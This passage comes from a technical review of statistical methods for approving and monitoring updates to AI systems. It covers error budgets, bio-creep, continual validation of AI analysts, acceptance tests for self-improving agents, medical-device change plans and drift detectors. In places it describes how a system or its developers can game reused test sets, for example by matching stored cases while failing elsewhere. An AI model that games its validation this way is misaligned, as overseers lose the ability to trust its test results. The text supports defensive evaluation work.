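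An exchange rate of about eight to one is useful when trials are expensive. But going from "fewer adverse scenarios" to "90% confident" is a judgement. Summer could bring fewer dangers overall but more of one that this car handles badly, such as low sun in its cameras.

### Reasons to believe that a change did no harm

The whole argument now depends on φ, so φ needs its own evidence. Salako and colleagues describe several common arguments, which support different kinds of belief.

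An engineer may add an independent monitor that can stop the system but can't prevent the existing safety action. The new system then fails only where the old one also failed, so its probability of failure, p, can't be higher, whatever the old p was. This justifies a belief in unconditional improvement, except for doubt about mistakes in the design or the analysis.

Fixing known bugs is a similar but less certain case. Salako and colleagues would set φ from how often fixes in comparable projects have made things worse.

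A company may instead replace a system with one built by better methods. The evidence is then about systems of each type in general. Most systems built by the better methods are more reliable, but this replacement may be a poor example, or the old system an unusually good one. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker belief, under which a very good old system (A) can be a bad sign for its replacement (B). Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers have long used records of earlier systems to assess mechanical ones, and that this is harder with software.

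The environment can also become easier for the system. If a test track presents the same kinds of situation as the road, but the difficult ones more often, the system should fail less often on the road than on the track. This holds only if the testers know which situations are difficult and reproduce each kind faithfully.

Retraining a neural network fits none of these arguments well. It changes the response to many situations at once, so nobody can show that the new failures are a subset of the old ones. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini add that makers may change a car to improve its performance, which need not improve its safety. The remaining argument relies on the history of earlier updates. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 comparable, harmless updates to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of updates do harm. If failures are rare, confirming that each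 update was harmless could take millions of trials. A φ of 99% for a retrained network is therefore hard to defend from history alone, and at 80% the old record loses most of its value.

### Are the prior beliefs just guesses?

A critic can fairly object that θ and φ are opinions, and that using them in a formula makes them look better founded than they are. The table of prior confidence shows how much they matter, since lowering θ from 90% to 80% more than doubles the distance, from 69 million to 144 million miles.

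Conservative Bayesian inference requires less guesswork than choosing an ordinary prior. The assessor states one or two numbers, which others can challenge, and doesn't have to specify a full prior distribution whose shape nobody can justify. Salako and Muhammad stress in their 2025 paper that the worst-case prior is the most pessimistic reading of the evidence that the stated beliefs allow, not what the assessor believes. As the assessor justifies more beliefs, the set of possible priors shrinks and the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

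The numbers can also be based on past systems or expert judgement. Zhao and colleagues would set a starting value for θ by finding what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be free of safety faults. Salako and Muhammad, in their 2026 paper on operational data, point to formal methods for turning expert judgement into probabilities. A large study of American nuclear risk used these methods where data were scarce. Salako and Muhammad also recommend repeating the calculation over the range of values that experts could defend. If the conclusion is the same across that range, the exact value doesn't matter.

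A strong prior belief in the safety of a driverless car often won't hold up under scrutiny. There are few earlier systems to compare the car with, and hardly any have driven enough miles to show whether they were a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues accept that how to support such strong beliefs needs more research. They hope that simple safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional means, will help. The method is more convincing for modest targets. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a system meets a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles needs under 1,000 failure-free miles to claim at most one failure in 1,000, compared with about 3,000 in a classical test. A company can check that kind of belief against other products within weeks.

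An assessor may also be tempted to choose the form of belief that gives the best answer, which Salako and colleagues call unethical and dangerous. This is harder to do if the assessor settles θ and φ in writing before seeing the calculation.

### Cautious choices that make claims too optimistic

A prior that is conservative for one question can be too optimistic for another. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit L has two points, with the bad one just above L. If an assessor instead wants the highest average failure rate compatible with the evidence, the worst prior still has two points, but the bad one is at roughly 1/n. That failure rate is high enough to raise the average, but a car with it would still have a fair chance of a clean record.

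Zhao and colleagues warn against borrowing this prior to calculate confidence in a limit. A calculation with their numbers shows that doing so can inflate confidence after only 1,000 fatality-free miles. At that point, the borrowed prior assumes that bad cars have about one fatality per 1,000 miles. Nearly two-thirds of such cars would already have had one, so confidence that the car matches human drivers rises from 90% to 96%. With the correct prior, it stays at 90%, because 1,000 miles provide almost no evidence about a rate of one fatality per 92 million miles. Each measure, including measures of future operation such as Bishop and colleagues' confidence horizon, needs its own proof of the worst case.

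Missing detail in the records can have a similar effect. For example, the log for the monitor that checks a car's planned manoeuvres might not separate missed dangers from false alarms. An assessor might then apply conservative Bayesian inference to the total number of failures and expect a cautious answer.

As long as there are no failures, the answer is the same with either kind of log. Salako and Muhammad then examine what happens after one failure. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor meets a goal of about one failure in 10 billion decisions, and believes each kind of failure has a probability of at least one in 10¹⁵ per decision. If the failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows which kind it was needs about 10 trillion more to return to 95% confidence. That is around a thousand times as many as the coarse log seems to require.

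A pessimistic assessor can reach a worse conclusion from the detailed log than from the total alone. If the failure was a missed danger, the assessor can consider the possibility that a good monitor almost never misses dangers and that nearly all its mistakes are false alarms. In that case, a missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only the total can't consider this possibility, so the worst case they find isn't the true worst case.

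If the assessor has to allow that a good monitor might never make one of the two kinds of mistake, one failure can reduce the worst-case confidence all the way to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. Few real assessors would have to accept this result, because tests of many pedestrian detectors have found both missed pedestrians and false detections. That is a reason to assume that even a good monitor has some small rate of each.

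When the details are lost, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible split of the failures between the two kinds and reporting the lowest confidence. Two unexplained failures could be two missed dangers, two false alarms or one of each, so the assessor checks all three. This restores the guarantee, but only for one version in one environment. After a significant update, the assessor again needs a belief about how the new version compares with the old.

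## Approving a long series of updates

If nobody can justify a belief about how a new version compares with the old one, the assessor has to test the new version without relying on the old one's results. A test at 95% confidence approves an unsafe version at most 5% of the time. But a system that learns for years goes through many versions, and each test is another chance to approve an unsafe one.

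### How approval errors add up

Suppose a developer submits 100 updates, all of them unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test. At least one passes with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

and on average five do. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the general formula, 1 − (1 − η)ᴳ for G unsafe updates that each pass with probability η. At 95% confidence, the chance that an unsafe version has passed exceeds one half after 14 updates. At 99.5% confidence it takes 139, so a higher confidence level only postpones the problem.

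Most real series will be less risky than this. If only 10 of the 100 updates are unsafe, the probability that at least one passes is 40%. The 5% chance of passing also applies only to versions just over the limit. A version that fails twice as often as allowed has a 0.25% chance of passing a failure-free test, and the probability that at least one of 100 such versions passes is only 22%. But an assessor can't rely on a series having few unsafe updates or on those updates being far over the limit. A developer who resubmits small variations until one passes may produce a long run of versions just over the limit, which is the worst case.

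### An error budget

An error budget fixes the total probability, δ, of ever approving an unsafe version and divides it among all updates. Nobody knows how many updates there will be, so the shares have to shrink fast enough for an endless series of them to have a finite sum. One choice is

share of update r = 6δ / (π²r²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these shares add up to δ. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the tests are not independent, so it is at most δ over the system's whole life.

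A smaller share requires a longer test. With δ = 0.05, a failure-free test of update r takes about (3.49 + 2 ln r)/p trials, where p is the claimed limit:

| Update | Share of the budget | Failure-free trials needed | Chance of passing for a version ten times as good as required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3.5/p | 71% |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 8.1/p | 44% |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 12.7/p | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.00000003 | 17.3/p | 18% |

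The first 100 tests take about 1,077/p trials in total, compared with about 300/p if every update is allowed the usual 5% risk. For a limit of one in 10,000, that is 10.8 million trials instead of 3 million. The developer does 3.6 times as much testing, and the worst-case risk of approving at least one unsafe version falls from 99.4% to 5%. If the developer knew in advance that there would be exactly 100 updates, giving each an equal share of 0.0005 would reduce the total to 760/p.

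By the hundredth update, the test also rejects a version ten times as good as required almost three times out of four. As with a single version, a longer test that allows some failures largely solves this. With 24/p trials and up to five failures allowed, the chance of wrongly approving the hundredth update is just as small, but the good version passes 96% of the time.

Rejected updates use up their shares too, because each attempt could have ended in a wrong approval. A developer who makes many careless submissions therefore faces longer tests later.

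### Test sets that developers learn from

With costs like these, developers have a strong reason to reuse one set of test cases for every new version. The calculation above doesn't apply to reused cases, because it assumes that the trials had no influence on the version being tested.

A system that fails in one of every 1,000 situations will fail about 30 times on a stored set of 30,000. If engineers patch each of those failures separately, the new version passes all 30,000, and the rule of three gives a failure probability of at most one in 10,000. In real use, the new version still fails about once in 1,000 situations, because the stored situations rarely recur exactly.

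Sun, Zeng and Wang prove that the gap can be as large as possible. A version could copy a safe system's decision on every stored case and make the wrong decision everywhere else. Developers can produce a milder form of this without cheating if they try many settings and keep whichever scores best on the stored cases, because part of the best score is luck.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how to reuse a holdout set, meaning data kept back for testing, when each new idea depends on earlier results. The method compares performance on the training data with performance on the holdout set. If the two roughly agree, it reports the training figure. Otherwise it reports the holdout figure with random noise added. This limits what each result reveals about the holdout set, so developers can test many more ideas before they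 start to fit that set.

Dwork and colleagues also show that short answers help, and the mathematics is simple for a pass-or-fail test. If developers learn only whether each version passed, there are 2ʳ⁻¹ possible sequences of answers before update r, and each sequence leads to one version that they might submit next. Over 100 updates, that makes fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. A set of N situations passes any given unsafe version with probability at most e^(−Np), so the assessor needs

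2¹⁰⁰ × e^(−Np) ≤ 0.05

which gives N of about 72/p. One stored set of that size can serve all 100 updates, in place of 1,077/p fresh situations. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes an algorithm by Blum and Hardt that uses a similar argument to keep the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions accurate.

Reusing a test set reduces the number of situations developers have to collect, but every version still has to run on the whole set, which takes about 7,200/p runs in total. Reuse suits developers whose test cases are hard to collect but easy to run. They also have to give up seeing which cases failed, which is usually what an engineer most wants to know. If the operational profile changes, the whole set goes out of date.

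### Gradual deterioration

A series of approvals can make a system worse even if every test gives the right answer. Suppose a program detects 95% of strokes on brain scans, and a regulator approves any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the version in use. Ten updates that each lose 0.9 points would all be approved, and the program would then detect 86% of strokes.

Statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it in software that a regulator allows to change under an automatic approval policy. The paper compares simple policies with no guarantee about error rates to two that control them, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR. In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under the policies without guarantees. The two error-controlling policies limited it and still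 approved most of the beneficial changes.

According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up study, methods of this kind control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. This condition will often not hold for medical software. If a hospital starts to treat older patients, for example, an update that was better last year may be worse now. The follow-up therefore looks for approval policies that still control errors when the distribution shifts.

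A simple way to stop small losses from adding up is to compare every update with one fixed reference version. In the stroke example, ten updates could then lose at most one point in total. However, the reference becomes outdated as the program improves. If the program later reaches 98%, an update that takes it back to 94% would still pass, so a developer may also want to compare each update with the version just before it.

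### Continual validation

Sun, Zeng and Wang's method, continual validation, combines an error budget, fresh trials and a fixed reference. They designed it for AI analysts, agents that analyse a study and decide whether the data support a conclusion such as "this generic drug is equivalent to the original". Here, failure means a Type I error, in which the analyst accepts a false conclusion. A trial is one study in which the conclusion is false, and p is the share of such studies in which the analyst accepts it. The usual limit on p is 5%.

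Small changes can have large effects on p. Sun, Zeng and Wang cite an agent with a 10% limit on its error rate. Its estimated error rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78% when its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5. Combining sound parts can also raise the error rate. Two equivalence tests each had an error rate near 5%, but an analyst that tried the second whenever the first failed to show equivalence had a rate of 5.87%.

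For each proposed update, the validator does the following:

1. It freezes the new version, including its model, prompts, tools, code and memory.
2. It assembles a set of scenarios in which the conclusion is false. One scenario might have 36 volunteers, 10% dropout and a drug exactly at the edge of the permitted range. If the update uses a new kind of information, the validator adds scenarios that vary it.
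3. It simulates new datasets for every scenario. Because this happens after the freeze, nobody can have tuned the version to them.
4. It runs the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same datasets and calculates an upper confidence bound on the new version's error rate in each scenario.
5. It deploys the version only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario. Otherwise the current version stays in use, and the proposer learns the result.

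The total budget is δ = 0.005. The validator sets aside 0.001 for possible mistakes about the reference analysis and divides the other 0.004 among updates by the formula above. Whatever anyone proposes, and however often, the probability of ever deploying a version with an error rate above 4.52% in a tested scenario is at most 0.5%. The limit is 4.52% rather than 5% to leave room for that unlucky case. Even if a wrongly approved version accepted every false conclusion, the overall error rate for any one decision would be at most

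0.995 × 0.0452 + 0.005 ≈ 0.05

The validator doesn't have to divide an update's share among the scenarios, because an unsafe version exceeds the limit in at least one scenario and can pass only if the bound for that scenario is wrong.

Comparing a new version with the reference analysis can reduce the number of simulations needed. If the validator already knows a limit on the reference's error rate, it only has to measure how often the new version adds or removes false conclusions. At the first update, with the reference at 4%, a version that adds none needs 1,414 simulated studies per scenario, compared with 28,008 if the validator measures its error rate from scratch. The saving is much smaller when a version changes many decisions. A version that adds false conclusions in 1.2% of studies and removes them in another 1.2% needs about 22,900.

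### Two analysts that kept changing

Sun, Zeng and Wang tested the method on two analysts. One uses studies of healthy volunteers to decide whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance. The other decides whether a shopping app should launch a new feature after a 14-day experiment. In both cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer, with instructions to find more true effects without losing safety. It proposed one update per round for ten rounds. Each deployment rule had 20 runs.

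| Deployment rule | Drug analyst: runs that deployed a version above 5% | App analyst: runs that deployed a version above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy every update | 100% | 60% |
| Test on one fixed set of simulated studies | 20% | 0% |
| Deploy if the update finds more true effects | 100% | 95% |
| Choose from a list of settings tested in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Without validation, error rates reached 0.098 for the drug analyst and 0.183 for the app analyst. With continual validation, they stayed at or below 0.045 and 0.044, respectively. The app analyst's error rate was highest, at up to 0.817, under the rule that rewarded finding more true effects. An analyst that accepts conclusions more readily will find more true effects and more false ones, and this rule counted only the true ones.

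Safety reduced power, the chance of detecting a true effect, somewhat. Sun, Zeng and Wang compared each rule with an ideal developer who knew every version's approximate error rate and power. Continual validation kept 82% of the ideal developer's power for the drug analyst and 96% for the app analyst. The list of settings tested in advance kept only 52% and 80%, because it couldn't include decision rules that the developer had not yet invented.

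Rejection was sometimes useful. In one run, the developer proposed checking the app's data every day, which raised the error rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the developer wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the threshold for the last day. Of the 30 updates rejected for the app analyst, 28 were over the limit and two were just below it.

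These experiments are good evidence that the procedure works in practice and doesn't block all progress, but they can't confirm the 0.5% lifetime risk. Twenty runs without a bad deployment are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 14% per run, and each run lasted only ten rounds. The 0.5% figure comes from the proof, so it depends on the proof's assumptions.

The main limitation is that the guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. Sun, Zeng and Wang checked the drug analyst in 690 other scenarios. The deployed versions' error rates exceeded 5% in at most 24 of them, and the highest was 5.8%. The scenarios where they exceeded 5% all came from two datasets that the validator had not used, and involved volunteers who dropped out for reasons related to their results. Drawing extra scenarios at random for each update narrows the gap in coverage. In a further experiment, it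 caught 12 updates that raised the error rate at sample sizes missing from the original set. But it can't help with a kind of situation that nobody thought to simulate. The proof also assumes that simulated studies follow the same distribution as real ones and that the analyst can't tell them apart.

A 5% limit is also very lenient by the standards of safety engineering. With a limit of one in 10,000, even a version that has no failures beyond the reference's would need about 74,000 simulated trials per scenario at the first update.

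Finally, the analyst's memory has to stay frozen while each version is in use. The analyst can save what it has learned for the next update, which then goes through validation.

### Acceptance tests for self-improving agents

Other researchers have built statistical tests for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or code. Such agents usually keep a change if it raises their score on a small set of tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, tested this rule on small language models whose answers varied from run to run, in a setting where no real improvement was available. The rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no benefit.

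PACE decides whether to accept a change by making a series of bets. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, which it multiplies by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The test can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. In the experiments, PACE accepted almost no useless changes.

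That 5% applies to each candidate separately, so errors can add up over a long run. ZayxShawn acknowledges this but argues that correcting for it is unnecessary in practice, because one correction that was tried sometimes missed the real improvement. The results come from five runs per setting on a reused set of 40 tasks, which is too little evidence to show that hundreds of updates would be safe.

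Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives each successive edit a smaller share of a total budget. The test also subtracts a penalty for the way an edit changes the situations the agent meets. Sengupta says that nobody has proved that the combination controls the total error when the agent proposes its own edits. Sengupta left this test out of the live coding experiments because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about it.

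REUSE, from Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, deals directly with reused test sets. The agent learns only which candidate won each round, if any, and the method divides its budget among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. If there are K candidates per round and p of the previous t − 1 rounds ended in a promotion (here p is a count, not a failure probability), the number of possible sequences is

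[(t − 1)! / (p!(t − 1 − p)!)] × Kᵖ

This number grows very quickly, so later candidates need much stronger evidence. For example, a test set might have 10,000 tasks, with eight candidates per round and old and new versions that differ on 5% of tasks. With a 5% budget, the paper's formula gives the smallest improvement the method can reliably detect as about 0.8 percentage points in the first round and 2.7 points in round 100, after ten promotions.

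In experiments of 200 rounds on a forest-classification task, up to 20.7% of the promotions made by competing methods were false, while REUSE made no false promotions. Despite this caution, its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative's.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, the newest of these tests. It compares a batch of candidates with the current version, taking the tasks in random order and stopping when the result is clear. It also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict new ones, which affects how fast it decides but not its error rate. On six recorded series in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert decided every round correctly after reading 19.4% of the scores on average. However, the guarantee covers only the scores on that set of tasks, so an agent could still improve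 more on those tasks than on others.

| Test | What a new version must show | What the error limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | Better than the current version | Each candidate separately |
| Sengupta's test | At most slightly worse than the current version | All edits together, but without a proof |
| REUSE | Better than the current version on tasks in general | All promotions |
| BranchCert | A required result against the current version on a fixed set of tasks | All rounds |
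| Continual validation | An error rate below a fixed limit in every scenario | All updates |

Only continual validation sets an absolute limit on failures. The other methods compare a new version with the current one, usually by how many tasks it completes, which can hide a rare danger. Suppose an update raises an agent's completion rate from 60% to 65% but makes it delete a user's files in one of 1,000 tasks instead of one in 10,000. A test of completed tasks would probably approve it. BranchCert can require that a candidate does no worse on a separate group of control tasks, but a group of 500 would probably contain no deletions. These comparisons help stop agents from collecting worthless changes, but showing that an agent is safe requires a separate test for the dangerous failure.

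### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulators have to decide how many updates a single approval can cover. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Under this guidance, a plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one.

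The evidence for each change therefore comes from the validation method in the plan, which the manufacturer chooses and the FDA reviews in advance. A plan that tests every update at 95% confidence lets errors accumulate, and one that compares each update only with the previous version can let the system deteriorate gradually. Sun, Zeng and Wang suggest that continual validation could supply the statistics for these plans.

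The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) expects the plans to be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time. The plans suit devices that learn in steps, because the manufacturer can validate each new version before release. A device that changes after every patient would have to save what it learns for occasional, tested updates, because its manufacturer would otherwise have to validate each change before the next patient arrived.

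The United Kingdom's medical device regulations don't yet include these plans, although its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), supports their use. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports a discussion in February 2026 among regulators, clinicians and companies, and is not official policy. Participants assumed that a plan can't cover a change to a device's intended purpose or risk class. Many thought retraining on more data from an already validated population might be a minor change, while adding data to serve a new population was generally a significant one. They worried that continuous training might count as a constant stream of significant changes.

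The participants also agreed strongly that regulators need to consider cumulative change, because many minor updates can together alter a device's risks. They did not settle when a series of small updates makes a new product. Using the version the regulator first approved as a fixed reference would help answer part of this question, because the manufacturer could report how far the current version's measured performance has moved from it.

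In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that the MHRA had set up a year earlier, published its recommendations. The trade publication HTN quotes the report in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Commission found that AI models need timely updates to stay safe and that the current rules do not easily allow them. It also found that checking all changes before a device goes on sale will become impractical as more devices adapt. It wants the MHRA to create clear ways to manage and authorise changes in advance.

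The official announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), adds that new models should start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and be given fuller authorisation based on their real-world performance. Monitoring would continue for as long as a device is in use. These are recommendations to the government, which has promised a formal response.

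## Watching for change and expanding deployment in stages

Approval before release applies to a version under the conditions in which it was tested, but the failure probability p can rise later even if the system is not updated. An operator can watch the results for signs of a rise and keep deployment small until there is enough evidence to expand it.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the assessor calculates it once, at a time chosen in advance. A monitor recalculates it after every batch of results, and each check is another chance to miss. With ten equally spaced checks on roughly normal data, the chance of at least one miss is about 19%. With 100 checks it is about 37%, and it approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

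Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with up to 1,000 simulated yes-or-no results. When they checked an ordinary lower limit with a 10% error rate only once, its error rate stayed within 10%, but when they checked continuously, it soon rose above that. They could keep the overall error rate within 10% by dividing it among the checks, as in the approval of a long series of updates. But that ignores the overlap between the data at successive checks, so it gives looser limits than necessary.

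Sequential tests solve the problem with bets, like those PACE uses to compare two versions of an agent. Here the bet is that p has risen. If the alarm sounds when the stake has grown 20-fold, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. Each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval would be at that point.

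### A change detector, step by step

A single long-running bet is slow to detect a recent change because it may have been losing for years. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, places a new bet of 1 before every trial and adds up the current values of all the bets.

Suppose p has been 1 in 10,000, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 1 in 1,000. After each trial,

new score = (old score + 1) × L

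where L is 10 after a failure, because failures are ten times as likely at the higher rate, and 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991, after a success. The operator raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold c.

While p stays at 1 in 10,000, L averages 1, so the score grows by 1 per trial on average. Reaching the threshold c therefore takes at least c trials on average. If c is one million, false alarms are on average at least a million trials apart, and a million trials at the old rate would produce about 100 failures.

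In a long run of successes, the score settles at about 1,110, where the new bets make up for the losses on the old ones. A failure then raises it to about 11,000. At the old rate, the next failure typically comes 10,000 trials later, when the score is back near 1,110. If p has risen to 1 in 1,000 and a failure comes every 1,000 trials, the score doesn't have time to fall back that far. It reaches 52,000 at the second failure, 217,000 at the third, 888,000 at the fourth and 3.6 million at the fifth, which triggers the alarm.

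Real failures come at irregular intervals. Allowing for this, and starting from the settled score, the averages are:

| Trials between false alarms (average, at least) | Trials from the tenfold rise to the alarm | Failures by the time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 4,700 | 4.7 |
| 10 million | 6,300 | 6.3 |
| 100 million | 7,900 | 7.9 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer requires only about 1.6 more failures per detection. But no threshold can avoid failures entirely, because detection depends on observing them.

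The number of failures before the change is detected also hardly depends on how small p is. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars matches the 2013 human rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and then becomes ten times as dangerous. A detector that allows one false alarm per 100 deaths expected at the old rate would take about 43 million miles to detect the change, and an average of 4.7 people would die before it did. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need nearly two years to drive that far and 10,000 cars would need a week, but the expected number of deaths would be the same.

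Smaller rises are much harder to detect. After a tenfold rise, each failure, together with the successes before it, multiplies the score by about 4 on average. After a doubling, the average multiplier is only about 1.2, even for a detector designed to detect one. The detector in the example would mostly miss a doubling, because the score would fall back between failures.

The operator also has to know the old p. A clean test provides only an upper limit, such as one in 10,000. If the true value was one in a million, p could rise a hundredfold before it reached the level the detector treats as normal.

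### Monitoring a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas estimate the old error rate instead of assuming it. Before release, they calculate an upper limit on the model's average loss from labelled cases, whose correct answers are known. After release, they keep updating a lower limit on its average loss in use. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a set tolerance. If the average loss never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance, even if conditions keep drifting.

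The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless changes. In one experiment, a neural network trained on clean images of handwritten digits received distorted ones in batches of 50. Only shifting the digits consistently made the network perform much worse, although a person would arguably find this the mildest of the distortions.

The method tracks the average loss since release, however, so when conditions drift, a long good record can hide a recent rise. If a model is wrong on 10% of its first 10,000 cases and 20% of later ones, its average error rate takes another 10,000 cases to reach 15%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same task and finds that the expected delay in detecting a rise in average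 loss is shorter when the rise is larger.

The method in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the model's prediction for each new case was from the truth and ranks this error among the errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method bets that the ranks are not equally likely, so its stake grows if, for example, large errors become more common.

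WATCH is also designed to adapt to harmless changes in a model's inputs. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to treat more young adults, who are well represented in the training data, no alarm is needed. WATCH detects the change with a second monitor that tracks only the inputs, then gives more weight to earlier patients who resemble the new ones. An alarm suggests either that the patients have changed too much for this correction or that the link between symptoms and disease has changed. A change in that link is the more likely explanation if the input monitor has detected nothing.

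Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods on three public datasets, in which they changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm, over 200 runs:

| Data | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | WATCH, at least 20,000 cases between false alarms on average | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit |
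|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is more than three times as fast under the strict limit. When both methods restart their tests to look for recent changes, most of this advantage disappears, and on the bike data all of it does. In a later revision, Prinster and colleagues added an assumption missing from their original theorem, that each new case may depend on which earlier cases occurred but not on their order. The correction does not affect the experiments.

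These delays are short because every case has an error to measure. Rare failures provide far less information. If a catastrophic error goes from 1 in 10,000 cases to 1 in 1,000 and nothing else changes, more than 99.9% of cases look the same as before. WATCH would probably not detect the change for a long time, so a safety monitor also has to count dangerous failures.

### Missing answers, late answers and near misses

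All these monitors rely on knowing whether trials succeeded, which can take a lot of work to find out. If staff check a random tenth of the trials, the detector in the worked example still requires 4.7 recorded failures, but about 47 will have occurred by then.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to guess the missing answers and corrects for that model's errors with the known answers, much as *Sim2Val* corrects a simulator with real drives. The limit on false alarms holds even if the guesses are poor, but good guesses make the estimate more precise.

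At each step of the tests, the monitor received one case with a known answer and 15 without. On images with gradually increasing noise, the average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the known answers. A monitor that used no known answers never raised it. In another test, a small language model began to receive harder questions, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the monitor that used only the known answers. These gains are modest, and the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

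Late results cause a different problem by delaying the alarm. Suppose a service runs 1,000 trials a day and p has risen to 1 in 1,000, so about one trial a day fails. With immediate results, the alarm comes after about five days. If each result takes 30 days to arrive, the alarm comes 30 days later, after about 30 more failures. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method keeps its limit on false alarms when results are late, but it can't remove this delay. Selective results are worse still, because if users report only the failures they notice, a change in reporting can look like a change in safety or hide one.

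Near misses offer an earlier warning because they are more common than accidents. If a fleet has 100 near misses for every crash, and both become ten times as frequent, the detector needs the same 4.7 events, but the fleet will have that many near misses before it has had a tenth of a crash on average. This works only if the ratio of near misses to crashes stays the same. A car that fails to see a pedestrian doesn't brake hard, so it may record no near misses before it hits someone. According to Bishop and colleagues, the main unsolved question in using such "leading indicators" is how they relate to actual accidents.

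### The confidence horizon

Monitoring detects a problem only after some harm has occurred, so an operator may want to limit how many people an unsafe system could affect before its safety is clearer. Companies commonly start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast such a fleet can grow.

The confidence horizon is the amount of further operation that the record supports at a required probability of no accident. An assessor can calculate it without showing that p is below some tiny limit. In the simplest version, the assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no safety-relevant fault, which would make p zero. The assessor then uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the most pessimistic way to distribute the remaining probability over other values of p.

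Suppose the assessor starts 92% confident, and the system completes T trials without an accident. To check whether the record supports another 5T trials, consider a faulty system. If it is very dangerous, it would probably have had an accident already. If it is only slightly dangerous, it will probably survive the next 5T trials too. The worst case lies in between, at a p of about 0.36/T. A system like that has a 70% chance of a clean record over T trials but only a 17% chance of surviving the next 5T. The clean record reduces the assessor's doubt from 8% to 5.7%, so the chance of an accident in the next 5T trials is

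0.057 × 0.83 ≈ 0.048

This is just under 5%, so the horizon is five times past operation.

The horizon is shorter in calendar time if the fleet is growing. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time since the first one. After time t, the fleet reaches six times its operation to date at time √6 × t, so the horizon is

(√6 − 1) × t ≈ 1.45t

After a year without an accident, the operator has 95% confidence in about another 17 months.

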